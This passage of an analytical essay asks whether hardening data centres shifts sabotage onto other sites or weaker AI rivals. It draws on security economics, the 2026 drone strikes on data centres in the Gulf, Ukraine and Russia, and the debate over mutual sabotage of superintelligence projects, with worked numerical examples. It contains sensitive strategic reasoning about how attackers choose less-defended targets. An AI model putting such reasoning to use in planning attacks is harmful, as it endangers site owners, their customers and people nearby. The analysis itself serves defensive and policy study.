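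Publicity may also persuade an attacker to give up. Bier adds an opportunity cost, which is what the attacker sacrifices by attacking, such as foreign aid, freedom from retaliation or the chance to attack somebody else. If this is worth 42 to the attacker in the example, he attacks the large site when he doesn't know about the hardening. Once he knows about it, he finds neither site worth attacking, so neither owner loses anything.

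Bier lists several cases in which secrecy may be better:

- **Defences that come in whole units.** A government that can't afford an air marshal on every flight does better to hide which flights have one, since a hijacker would simply take another plane.
- **Defences that give away what is valuable.** An attacker who doesn't know which building matters can look for the one with the most guards. The owner might conceal its defences, or guard a worthless building to mislead him.
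- **Attackers who like a challenge.** Like the terrorists who would rather destroy a well-defended target, some computer hackers take pride in breaking into well-defended systems.
- **Defences in the wrong places.** If an owner has protected its least valuable site, an announcement would send the attacker to a better one.

The second case probably matters most to an AI laboratory that rents space in several ordinary data centres. An outsider may not know which of them holds the computers training the laboratory's newest model, and a new ring of guards around one would show him which it is. It matters much less for a huge purpose-built site that is well known in the industry.

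In Zhuang and Bier's model (*Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, 2007), an attacker who sees stronger defences may put in less effort, because the attack has become less profitable, or more effort, to make up for a lower chance of success. Announcing stronger defences might discourage a criminal but lead a well-funded state to send a larger team.

### What a data centre can hide

The comparison with cars is limited because much of the protection against sabotage cannot be hidden. Anyone can see a fence from the road, satellites can photograph an air-defence battery, and reinforced walls take months to build. The attacker will know about these measures even if the owner doesn't announce them, as with the advertised Fords. So some deflection is likely if he has another target he values nearly as much.

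Network monitoring, traps for intruders and checks on employees are easier to conceal, but the secrecy is only partial. An employee recruited as a saboteur knows what questions the laboratory asked when it hired him, though he may not know which of his actions on its computers set off an alarm.

Hidden protection also deters a saboteur less than it deters a car thief. A chop shop that takes 50 cars a year will probably steal one with a transmitter even when few cars have them. A saboteur who plans a single attack takes that risk only once. If a fifth of data centres have secret monitoring good enough to catch him, he has a one-in-five chance of being caught, and a state may mind losing an agent much less than a thief minds prison. Hidden measures would discourage him only if most sites had them and he knew it.

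Keeping the details secret also doesn't prevent deflection if the attacker can guess who is protected. The Mexican thieves never saw a transmitter, but they knew which models carried one. A saboteur may likewise assume that the richest laboratories monitor their networks closely and that small projects do not. A laboratory that publishes its security standards to reassure customers or regulators makes this guess easier, and the attacker can then choose another target without knowing the details of its monitoring.

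## Data centres attacked in 2026 and what host countries did

Between March and December 2026, air attacks damaged or destroyed data centres in the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Ukraine and Russia. Doug Madory of the cybersecurity company Infoblox told Scientific American that drone strikes on data centres first became commonplace that year (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

To tell whether defences deflected any of these attacks, we would need to know why the attacker chose each site, whether it passed over a better-defended one, and where it struck after someone added defences. Owners and governments have published far more about the damage than about these questions. The attackers were also armies in open wars, so their choices are a limited guide to what a saboteur would do.

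### Two Amazon sites in the Gulf

On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. According to *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), the strikes were retaliation for the American and Israeli attack on Iran. An Amazon site in Bahrain was also damaged, but accounts of the cause differ. *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide for developers by the law firm WilmerHale, attributes the damage to a nearby strike, while *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) attributes it to debris from a downed drone. The Slovenian newspaper Delo reports in *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih* that it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the site.

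If the debris account is right, the Bahrain site may have been damaged because something else was being defended. Shooting down a drone protects its intended target, but the wreckage can hit a neighbouring site, so harm can move without the attacker choosing a new target.

The strikes interrupted bank payments and ride-hailing services in the region. In September, after trying for a long time to recover some customers' data, Amazon concluded that it was permanently lost.

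Clancy and Naugle describe the strikes in the Emirates as deliberate, but that does not show whether Iran preferred these buildings to better-guarded ones. Jones calls many Gulf data centres soft targets and quotes the analyst Jesse Marks, who notes that Gulf states have long defended oil refineries and desalination plants as critical infrastructure. Marks asks whether data centres get the same protection or count as "commercial real estate outside the security perimeter". If they were outside it, Iran may have hit them partly because the refineries were harder to reach, which would be deflection from one industry to another. However, nobody has shown that Iran considered the refineries and gave up on them.

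About a month later, Iran warned that it considered a list of American companies, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Nvidia, Boeing and Palantir, to be military targets in the Gulf. It then threatened to destroy Stargate, a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates linked to OpenAI. According to Clancy and Naugle, Iran had not carried out these threats by June. Better defences around the site might explain this, but Iran may also have been bluffing, or the course of the war may have changed.

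### Kyiv and Dnipro

Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres were more numerous. Prime Minister Sergiy Koretskyi said Russia had hit ten in Kyiv in September alone, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Russia steps up attacks on Ukraine's digital infrastructure, Kyiv says*.

Russia's Defence Ministry gave military reasons for many of these strikes. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), a Russian report, lists the reasons site by site. The ministry said that the De Novo data centre processed intelligence for the Ukrainian army, that New-Telco carried the Ukrainian defence ministry's internet traffic, and that United DC provided international connections for the security services.

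These statements are weak evidence of motive, because Russia would have reason to make them whatever its aims were. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák, cited in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, says a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military operations and destroying it gives a definite military advantage. The ministry's reasons closely fit the first condition. But the ministry also called the strikes a "forced digital detox", which suggests that disrupting civilian life was one aim.

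Mačák's examples of military use include running AI tools for an army. A laboratory that sells such tools to an army therefore gives that army's enemies both a motive and a legal argument for attacking its data centres. Its choice of customers may affect its risk of attack as much as its physical security does.

On 23 September, a Russian attack destroyed a Kyiv data centre belonging to MiroHost, a company that registers internet addresses and hosts websites. Its staff were in a shelter elsewhere. Only about one customer in twenty lost service, because MiroHost had already reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

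In the latest strike, on the night of 2 December, Russian drones hit a data centre in Dnipro. Russia's Defence Ministry said the Ukrainian army used it to process intelligence and satellite images. The extent of the damage was not known when CNews reported the strike. Kyiv had fewer working data centres left to hit, which explains the move to Dnipro better than deflection does. Ukraine's digital minister, Oksana Ferchuk, had said that many in the city had stopped operating, according to UA.News' *Data centers in Kyiv have been damaged*.

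### Yandex, Sberbank and VK

On the night of 8 October, Ukrainian drones hit a data centre in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Strikes on its sites in the Kaluga and Vladimir regions followed within three days. Yandex said work at Sasovo had stopped completely, part of the Kaluga site was out of action and the Vladimir site was offline (Benson, 2026, *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*). Kyiv described the attacks as retaliation for Russia's strikes on similar targets.

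The Sasovo site was an obvious target for anyone who wanted to slow Russian AI, because it was Yandex's largest data centre and housed two of the three supercomputers on which the company trains its models. But it also stood on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool maker that supplies Russia's defence industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* leaves open whether the drones were aimed at the computers, the factory or both. If the factory was the target, Yandex's mistake was putting its data centre there, and more guards around the servers would not have changed the attacker's choice.

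Other companies bore much of the loss. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* reports that the Sasovo strike disrupted services at Russian Railways, the mobile operator MegaFon and T-Bank. The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia* reports that when the Vladimir site went offline, failures spread to banking apps and shops, and that the strike cut power to parts of the city. Protecting such a site spares the owner's customers and neighbours harm that may never appear in the owner's accounts, so the protective spillover *S* could be large here.

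On 14 October, drones hit Russia's biggest data centre, in Balakovo, which belongs to the state-controlled bank Sberbank. By 18 October they had also struck a data centre of the social media company VK.

### Did defences send the drones elsewhere?

The Balakovo strike could be read as evidence against deflection. According to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report published by KSL, Sberbank said all its systems were working normally, and some commentators concluded that its data centres were better protected than Yandex's. If they were, the attackers did not avoid the stronger target, and protection reduced the damage without moving the attack elsewhere.

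A simpler explanation for the lack of disruption is that the Balakovo site was still under construction, as The Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* notes. Sberbank's most advanced working supercomputer was in Moscow. A strike on an unfinished data centre would interrupt few services, however well it was guarded.

The best hint of deflection is that the October strikes hit six regions outside the Moscow area. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) lists them as Vladimir, Kaluga, Leningrad, Nizhny Novgorod, Ryazan and Saratov. Serhiy Petrenko, a former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business, estimated that about 80% of Russia's data centres are in Moscow and the surrounding region. On that estimate, if Ukraine had picked five data centres at random, the chance of missing the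 Moscow area every time would have been about one in 3,000. Air defences around a capital are usually strong, so Ukraine may have sent its drones where defences were thinner.

But the attackers probably did not choose the sites at random. Sasovo was Yandex's largest site and Balakovo the largest in the country, so an attacker who wanted the biggest targets would have attacked both. The three Yandex strikes may also reflect one decision to hit that company. And if Petrenko's "surrounding region" includes the neighbouring provinces, where three of the sites stood, there is little left to explain.

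The October strikes also cannot show where the attackers went after defences improved. Only ten days separated the first strike from the one on VK, and reinforcing a building takes much longer than that. Russia's Digital Development Ministry seems to have sent out its advice on protecting data centres on 21 October.

Even a longer record of attacks would come from a war. Russia's Defence Ministry claimed to have shot down 479 Ukrainian drones on the night of the Vladimir strike. An army that can launch hundreds of drones in one night can attack well-defended and poorly defended sites together, whereas a saboteur with one team has to choose between them. Deflection could therefore be rare in these wars but common in covert sabotage.

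Retaliation also influenced the choice of targets. President Zelensky said Ukraine responds to Russian attacks "in mirror-like fashion", so Russia's attacks on Kyiv's data centres probably made Russian ones more likely targets. This external effect of attacking would arise even if nobody hardened anything. Neither government hid its part in the attacks for long. But a state that needs to deny its part in sabotage may prefer a target where a fire could pass for an accident, even if a more valuable one is no better guarded.

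### What protection costs

Most security at data centres was designed for intruders on the ground. John Bekisz of the consultancy Guidepost told Jones that companies already use blast-proof windows, vehicle barriers and doors that resist forced entry, mainly against car bombs and smuggled explosives. Peter Judge, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, suggests defending against drones with screens around generators and ventilation units, overhead nets to hinder aerial reconnaissance, and a mix of radar, cameras and radio sensors to give warning.

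An investment director at the Russian firm KAMA FLOW, quoted in TechRadar's *Ryssland vill kamouflera sina datacenter för att skydda dem mot bombningar* (2026), estimated that the cheaper of these measures (shields, nets, sensors and duplicate connections) add up to 5–10% of a site's cost. He compared this with losing 87% of the site's value and several months of work.

Building underground costs much more than building above ground. UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground* puts the premium at 30–40% in Russia, where an ordinary data centre costs 1.2 to 1.3 billion roubles per megawatt of computing equipment. Larry Hall, who owns a bunker business in Kansas, told Jones that a nuclear-hardened bunker in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as building above ground. His business makes his price well informed, but it also gives him no reason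 to play down the need for bunkers. The two estimates are hard to compare because Hall's excludes energy, cooling and servers and assumes protection against a nuclear attack.

The Russian figures allow a rough calculation of when protection is worth buying. Assuming a successful strike destroys 87% of a site's value, the table shows how many percentage points a measure must take off the chance of such a strike, over the life of the site, to repay its cost. The first column of results counts only the owner's gain. The other two count the whole group's gain, assuming no protective spillover. One uses the deflection ratio for the fitted cars in Mexico (0.18), and the other uses the higher invented ratio for the first fence (0.8).

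| Added cost of the measure | Owner alone | Group, *D* = 0.18 | Group, *D* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (nets and screens, low estimate) | 6 | 7 | 29 |
| 10% (nets and screens, high estimate) | 11 | 14 | 57 |
| 30% (underground, low estimate) | 34 | 42 | never repaid |
| 40% (underground, high estimate) | 46 | 56 | never repaid |

Drones hit three of Yandex's five large data centres in four days. An owner facing those odds would gain from nets and might well gain from going underground. If four-fifths of the harm then fell on other owners, each underground site would leave the owners as a group worse off. But the table leaves out the losses of Yandex's customers, which could easily reverse that result, and it assumes that a net stops a drone. Oleksandr Olshansky, MiroHost's president, doubts that physical protection can work in a combat zone unless the site is deep underground, which he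 considers unrealistic.

Time may matter more than money to an AI company. Hall estimates that an underground data centre takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. UA.News reports a forecast that Russia could build five to ten underground centres of 5 to 10 megawatts each by 2031, for a total of at most 100 megawatts. The Vladimir site alone had 40 to 50 megawatts. So even if the plan succeeds, most of Russia's computing will stay above ground, where attackers can reach it.

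### Copies instead of walls

Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in different regions. MiroHost did this for both its data and its services, and Olshansky says it had to roughly double its computing capacity. Madory says many cloud customers don't do this because of the cost and the technical work.

Backup capacity is usually invisible from outside, so, like a hidden safe, it doesn't shift attacks to other owners. Russia destroyed MiroHost's building even though the company had backup capacity abroad. Russia either didn't know about the backup or wanted to destroy the building anyway.

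An AI laboratory can store copies of a trained model, which is a set of files, in several places, but it can't copy the thousands of chips that produced the model. Yandex's supercomputers ran on Nvidia chips, and the internet expert Mikhail Klimarev told Reuters that sanctions could make replacing them slow. A laboratory that lost its main site would still have its models but might wait months or years to train the next one.

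### What governments did

Data centre owners can put up nets, but Stokel-Walker explains that aviation law usually forbids anyone to jam or shoot down a drone without official permission, and that some newer drones send no radio signals that a jammer could block. That leaves air defence to the host country. Reuters reported in October that Russia's digital ministry was in talks with the military about protecting data centres.

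Ukraine had to protect its data centres during a shortage of air-defence weapons. When such weapons are scarce, a battery sent to guard a data centre leaves a power station or a block of flats with less cover, so protecting one target can raise the danger to another even if the attacker's plans don't change. Ferchuk's ministry relied instead on copies of government data in underground centres and in clouds abroad.

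Russia sorted its data centres into three tiers. The Kyiv Independent, citing the newspaper Kommersant, describes the top tier as sites whose loss could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more. The second covers regional or economic systems that could fail for four hours or more, and the third covers corporate sites whose loss would hurt only their owners. The ministry recommends underground, reinforced structures and electronic jamming for the most important sites. The governor of Kemerovo, a mining region, proposed putting data centres in worked-out quarries.

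A government that ranks sites this way acts like Bier's single defender, who protects some locations more and lets the attacker find the others. Any strike that moves from a ministry's data centre to a corporate one should do less harm to the state, so *D* may be low by the government's own measure. Owners in the third tier may see this differently, since they could face more attacks and have to pay for their own protection. An August decree also lets the state take over the administration of poorly protected facilities, which gives owners another reason to spend more.

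In November, President Putin ordered private data centres to set aside 10% of their capacity for Russian information services. Owners may keep using it until the government calls on it, and must then hand it over within 24 hours. Individual owners would be unlikely to provide such a shared reserve themselves, because most of the benefit goes to others. Kommersant's sources estimate that nearly 90% of Russia's cloud capacity is already in use, so the reserve may be hard to keep free.

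### When the target moves

An owner can also move the target itself. Unlike deflection, moving a project out of danger need not lead to an attack on anyone else. The old host country may lose jobs and tax revenue to the new one, which may also take on some of the risk.

Relocation can look like deflection in a count of attacks. According to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026), Yandex announced on 26 October that it had moved all three of its supercomputers to new computing sites and that the strikes had not damaged them. If drones later hit one of those sites, a list of attacks would show strikes in two places, although the attacker would have been following the same machines. Yandex also removed the locations of its data centres in four regions from its own maps, probably too late to hide sites that Ukraine had already found.

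Moving a backup site abroad can offer protection that distance within a country does not. Russia might avoid striking even an unprotected site in Poland, because that would be an attack on Poland. The strike would then be deterred, unless Russia found another site it valued as much. But a border doesn't always help. Iran attacked American companies' buildings in host countries, including the Emirates.

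Russian companies also began to look abroad. Yevgeny Svidersky of the cloud company ITGlobal.com said in November that interest in foreign sites had risen sharply, and that Kazakhstan was the favourite and Belarus another option. Kommersant's sources said some firms had begun to transfer work, though on an unknown scale. Alexey Borshchov, who plans AI projects at a Russian firm, said the aim was to have a backup rather than to move the main infrastructure.

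Kazakhstan has little spare data centre capacity. According to Pravda.Ru's *Russian Firms Seek Data Center Capacity in Kazakhstan Amid Domestic Saturation*, the facilities of its national operator, Kazakhtelecom, total about 25 megawatts and are 95% full, leaving little more than one megawatt free. A planned "Data Center Valley" would add 304 megawatts. Another large complex is meant for an American tenant and is unlikely to accept Russian customers.

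Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said he would rather data centres went underground than abroad, as reported in Kommersant's *Минцифры предпочтет, чтобы дата-центры «уходили под землю», а не за границу* (2026). His ministry plans support such as cheap loans for building data centres in the regions. Another November decree lets companies use foreign capacity temporarily if the FSB, Russia's security service, agrees. These rules may push companies towards building underground, the more expensive form of protection, because the state wants to control the computers as well as keep them safe.

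Host countries may also come to compete for projects on safety. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stokel-Walker that the Gulf states' closeness to regional conflicts could make future data centres there harder to justify, while the United States and China have more room to build far from danger. The Gulf's land and cheap energy may still outweigh the risk for many investors. If a company is going to build its data centre somewhere in any case, countries that buy air defences to attract it are partly bidding against each other, and each can end up spending more than it would choose to spend on protection alone. But air defences also protect people nearby, so some of that spending would be worthwhile even if the investor went elsewhere.

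## Whether sabotage would shift to weaker AI rivals

Russia, Ukraine and Iran struck data centres during wars they were already fighting. Writers on AI and national security worry more that one great power will disrupt another's most advanced AI project in peacetime because it fears what the project will produce. Their main fear is superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. The best-known plan for managing the danger would have states deliberately leave their largest AI data centres open to sabotage.

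### The case for staying vulnerable

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang set out the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the argument and answered its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

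They argue that a state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons so quickly that its rivals' nuclear arsenals no longer protected them. If it lost control of the AI, the rivals would be in danger too. Either way, the rivals have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this may slow down or accept inspections. The threat of sabotage would apply above all to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the hoped-for benefits as slower development, more time for safety research and no single country or company dominating the others.

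In this debate, "deterrence" usually means discouraging an AI project by threatening to sabotage it, not discouraging the sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja think no state could protect such a project quickly without falling behind. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing all of this would take time and effort away from research.

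The estimates from Russia and Kansas give a rough idea of what owners would give up by building underground. If building underground costs 30–40% more, the same construction budget buys 23–29% less capacity. An owner who could have finished an above-ground site in a year and a half would also wait at least three years for an underground one.

Under the plan, states would forgo some protection even if they could afford it. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states avoid any hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They argue that if a state hardens its project anyway and refuses inspections, other states will have ample evidence of its hostile intentions. A commenter on an essay critical of the plan suggested that states might even agree to keep their computing concentrated in large sites and disclose their locations, so that rivals could always disrupt it.

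This objection to hardening does not depend on attacks moving to other targets. Fortifying an AI project harms a rival state by removing its means of stopping something it fears, and that harm remains even if every saboteur gives up. The deflection ratio *D* could therefore be zero while the external effect is very large.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask whether states could make an agreement about AI similar to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, such as a ban on data centres in bunkers or on submarines. The treaty limited missile defences that might undermine nuclear deterrence. A country with good enough defences could attack first and block the retaliation, so both sides were safer if both stayed vulnerable.

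The comparison is imperfect because the treaty protected each side's ability to hit back after a first strike, while an agreement against fortified data centres would protect the ability to strike first. The RAND researcher Mazarr objects to MAIM on these grounds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could get away with striking first.

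States could not leave their data centres completely open, either. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from obtaining the technology, yet weak enough for rival governments to monitor and disrupt the project. They leave unresolved whether laboratories' security will fall within that range.

### Whether sabotage can stop a project

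David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that attacks would probably delay a project without ending it. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt the most advanced AI development. Developers can go back to the last working version, and an attacker would struggle to disable computers spread over several sites and owners. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them.

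If delay is not enough, the attacker has to threaten something else that the rival values. Abecassis therefore expects pressure to attack targets unrelated to AI, or to threaten general hostilities. He also doubts that states could settle on when sabotage becomes justified, because AI takes over AI research gradually.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that owners can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the work elsewhere. An attack might also bring severe retaliation, since the United States said in 2018 that it might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its AI projects, makes their progress hard to judge from outside and commits to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong agreements on limits.

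Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, had earlier criticised the plan in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mazarr recalls their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Each side would also have to rely on unreliable intelligence to decide when to attack, and they feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They added that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival wrecks, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

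Mazarr now recommends that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and that the United States hide, disperse, harden and duplicate parts of its AI infrastructure, which is nearly the opposite of a ban on fortification. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment would justify a war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, partly to discourage conflict.

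Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence itself. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack with or without agreed rules. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. They also think a threat can work without an exact limit, citing American warnings about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

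They also reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. The threat alone would force a determined rival to spend heavily on hardening, leaving less for research. A state that makes such threats would therefore want its rival to overspend on protection. This is plausible, but it fits badly with the wish to keep data centres unfortified, because a threat that makes a rival harden its project weakens the next threat. Barnett and Scher similarly worry that the methods available for actual sabotage might run out as each side uses them and strengthens its defences.

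### What the saboteur wants

Even if sabotage can disrupt a leading AI project, securing that project shifts attacks to a weaker rival only if attacking the rival would serve the saboteur's purpose.

A state that fears the leading project gains almost nothing from disrupting a small one. Barnett and Scher list past cases of state sabotage, including Allied operations against Germany's nuclear weapons work in the Second World War and cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. The attackers wanted to stop a particular programme, and attacking a less advanced one in another country would not have achieved that.

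If the leading project tightens its security, such a state is more likely to change its method, as Bono expects of states with a large stake, or to attack something the project needs. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists energy infrastructure as a possible target.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hardening would stop ten attacks on the leading project, each of which would do it 100 in damage. The attacker redirects four of them at the same project by another method, and they do as much damage as before. Three move to a power station or supplier, where each does 50 in damage to the project and 40 to other people. The attacker abandons the remaining three. The project's losses fall from 1,000 to 550, a saving of 450, while the moved attacks do 120 in damage to others. *D* is therefore 120 divided by 450, or about 0.27, even though none of the attacks moved to a smaller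 laboratory.

That figure depends heavily on what else the power station supplies. If each attack on it cost other people 150, because a city lost electricity too, *D* would be 1, and the hardening would save society nothing.

A state that wants to punish the country hosting data centres, or the country whose companies own them, has far more substitute targets. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, notes that Iran followed its strikes in the Gulf with a target list of dozens of facilities run by American companies. An attacker with a list that long can skip a well-defended site and lose little. According to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, Russia may find new ways to threaten data centres in northern Europe, particularly through hostile acts short of open war.

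Suppose nine in ten of the attacks prevented at one site move to another site in the same country, where they do four-fifths as much harm. *D* is then 0.72. A small AI project might be attacked next simply because of where it rents its computers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats the location of the most advanced sites as both a strategic and a commercial choice. A small project that follows the large ones abroad also exposes itself to attack by the host country's enemies.

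Like Bier's defender with several locations, the host government would count most of the moved losses as its own. It therefore has a reason to protect the smaller sites, but only those within its borders. If it protected all of those well, the attacker might turn to a port or a refinery, or to the same companies' buildings in a neighbouring country.

Criminals who want a ransom look for an easy victim who can pay. Suppose 80% of the attacks that a large laboratory prevents move to weaker organisations, where each does 30% as much damage. Then *D* is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Most of those organisations will have nothing to do with AI, because a criminal shut out of a laboratory can try a hospital or a law firm.

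Extremists who oppose AI are more selective about which industry they attack but may not care much which company. If six in ten of their attacks move, and each does four-fifths as much harm, *D* is 0.48, and smaller AI projects suffer all of the moved harm. The assumed share in the table's other three cases is a quarter.

| Attacker | *D* | Part of *D* that falls on smaller AI projects |
|---|---|---|
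| State that wants to stop the leading project | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| State that wants to punish a host country | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Criminals who want a ransom | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Extremists opposed to AI | 0.48 | 0.48 |

These are guesses, but one result is fairly robust. Even if only a quarter of the extremists' attacks moved, smaller projects would bear 0.2 of the harm avoided, more than in any other row. The attackers most likely to turn to weaker AI rivals are those who hate the industry as a whole, and they usually have fewer resources than states.

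If the harm that extremists redirected from the large laboratory were spread across 50 small projects, each project's expected loss would rise by only about a hundredth of what the laboratory had saved. A small firm would hardly notice the added risk until it was attacked, and it might not survive damage that a large laboratory could absorb.

Where attacks move when a laboratory adds protection also depends on which attackers the protection stops. Ordinary measures, such as guards and competent network security, mostly stop criminals and extremists, so early spending is the most likely to move attacks to smaller projects. Measures strong enough to stop a state cost far more, and the attacks they prevent are more likely to move to power supplies, suppliers or other national assets. If states agreed to keep security at the level Barnett and Scher describe, high enough to stop criminals but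 too low to stop governments, they would keep the measures most likely to shift attacks to small projects and give up those least likely to.

### When the attacker cannot tell who leads

Even a state that cares only about the leading project might attack another by mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to track each other's progress reliably than MAIM's supporters admit.

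In a hypothetical example, an attacker thinks there is a 60% chance that laboratory A leads, a 38% chance that laboratory B leads, and a 2% chance that the leader is a small project with a secret breakthrough. An attack on any of them would succeed half the time. Attacking A therefore has a 30% chance of disrupting the true leader, compared with 19% for B and 1% for the small project. If A improves its security until attacks on it succeed only 30% of the time, the chance of disrupting the leader by attacking A falls to 18%, and the attacker chooses B.

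The small project remains a poor substitute target, since the attacker would prefer it only if the chance of success fell below about 1.7% at A and 2.6% at B. Uncertainty about which project is ahead therefore spreads the risk of sabotage among the few projects near the front and adds little risk for the rest, unless a small project falsely claims a breakthrough.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which a country hardens its projects and also hides their progress. Hiding a project's progress, unlike hiding an alarm, changes how valuable a target it appears to be. An attacker who can no longer tell whether the project is ahead may turn to a more open rival or try to disrupt several projects at once.

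### When a rival's loss is a gain

An AI laboratory may benefit from the harm that a moved attack does to a rival, rather than just ignore it. The disrupted rival's customers need another supplier, and the laboratory gains time in the race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that it is in nobody's interest for countries to race to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every mental task). Supporters of racing want to slow their country's competitors without slowing its own work. A laboratory or government that sees itself in such a race will therefore partly welcome an attack moving to a competitor.

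Gaining business from a rival's losses can make protection worth buying when it otherwise would not be. Suppose a laboratory expects attacks to cost it 10, half of which is business that would go to its rival. For 12, the laboratory can move the attacks to the rival, which would then expect to lose 8, with 4 of that going to the laboratory. The laboratory avoids a loss of 10 and gains 4, so it is 2 ahead after paying for protection. If it gained nothing from the rival's losses, it would be 2 behind and would not buy.

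The purchase leaves the two companies much worse off together. It costs 12 and reduces their combined expected loss only from 5 to 4. The loss was 5 beforehand because the rival's gain offset half of the laboratory's loss.

The same motive makes defenders spend more to avoid being the one attacked. In the contest where two defenders face one certain attack that costs its victim 100, each spends 25. If the one that escapes also gains 50 from the other's misfortune, avoiding the attack is worth 150 to each of them, and each spends 37.5. Together they spend 75 to decide who suffers an attack that costs them jointly only 50, the victim's loss of 100 minus the other's gain of 50.

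An attack on one laboratory can also harm the whole industry. After a serious attack, insurers might raise premiums for all laboratories, and governments might shut down sites until they had inspected them. If the laboratory that escaped still lost 50 from these effects, avoiding the attack would be worth only 50 to it, and each defender in the contest would spend 12.5. Large competitors that sell similar products probably gain from each other's trouble in the short run. They may gain less from an attack on a small project, which has few customers to lose and barely competes with them.

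### When the lead changes hands

Hardening can also move an attack by changing which project is ahead. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States when they wrote. If a leading project with a six-month advantage lost a year by moving underground, its closest rival would take the lead. A state that wanted to stop whichever project was in front would then target the rival instead.

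Quick, cheap protection at the leading project may also protect the runner-up, because the leader stays in front and keeps the attacker's attention. If the leader does not harden and a saboteur sets it back by a year, the runner-up becomes the new leader and the next target. The same happens if protection is so slow and expensive that the leader loses its lead.

Whether sabotage would shift depends largely on who the attacker is. A country with the second-best project has no reason to continue the sabotage once its own project is ahead, but a third country still does. Hendrycks and Khoja give Russia as an example of a country with a weak AI programme that might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

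Weaker projects have reason to invest in protection whether or not sabotage shifts to them. According to a July 2026 RAND analysis, even a modest advantage in resilience could help firms or countries that lose the race to advanced AI pull ahead in the longer competition that follows. The analysis covers AI incidents in general, but its reasoning also applies to sabotage. A third-place project that can keep working through repeated attacks may end up ahead of faster rivals.

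### Suppliers in common

Small AI projects buy chips, electricity and computing time from many of the same companies as large ones. If a saboteur can't reach a hardened laboratory and disrupts its supplier instead, the attack also harms small projects that use that supplier, even though they weren't the target.

Sabotaging a chip supplier may hurt small AI projects more than a large laboratory. Suppose a company makes 100 advanced chips a month and sells 80 to a large laboratory and 20 to ten small projects. If sabotage halves its output and the company serves its largest customer first, the laboratory gets 50 chips and the small projects get none. If the company instead cuts every order by the same proportion, each customer loses half.

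Countries are in a similar position. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* notes that a nation unable to design or build its own chips depends on foreign suppliers, who can cut it off. The researchers it covers did not model disruption of the chip supply and listed it for later study.

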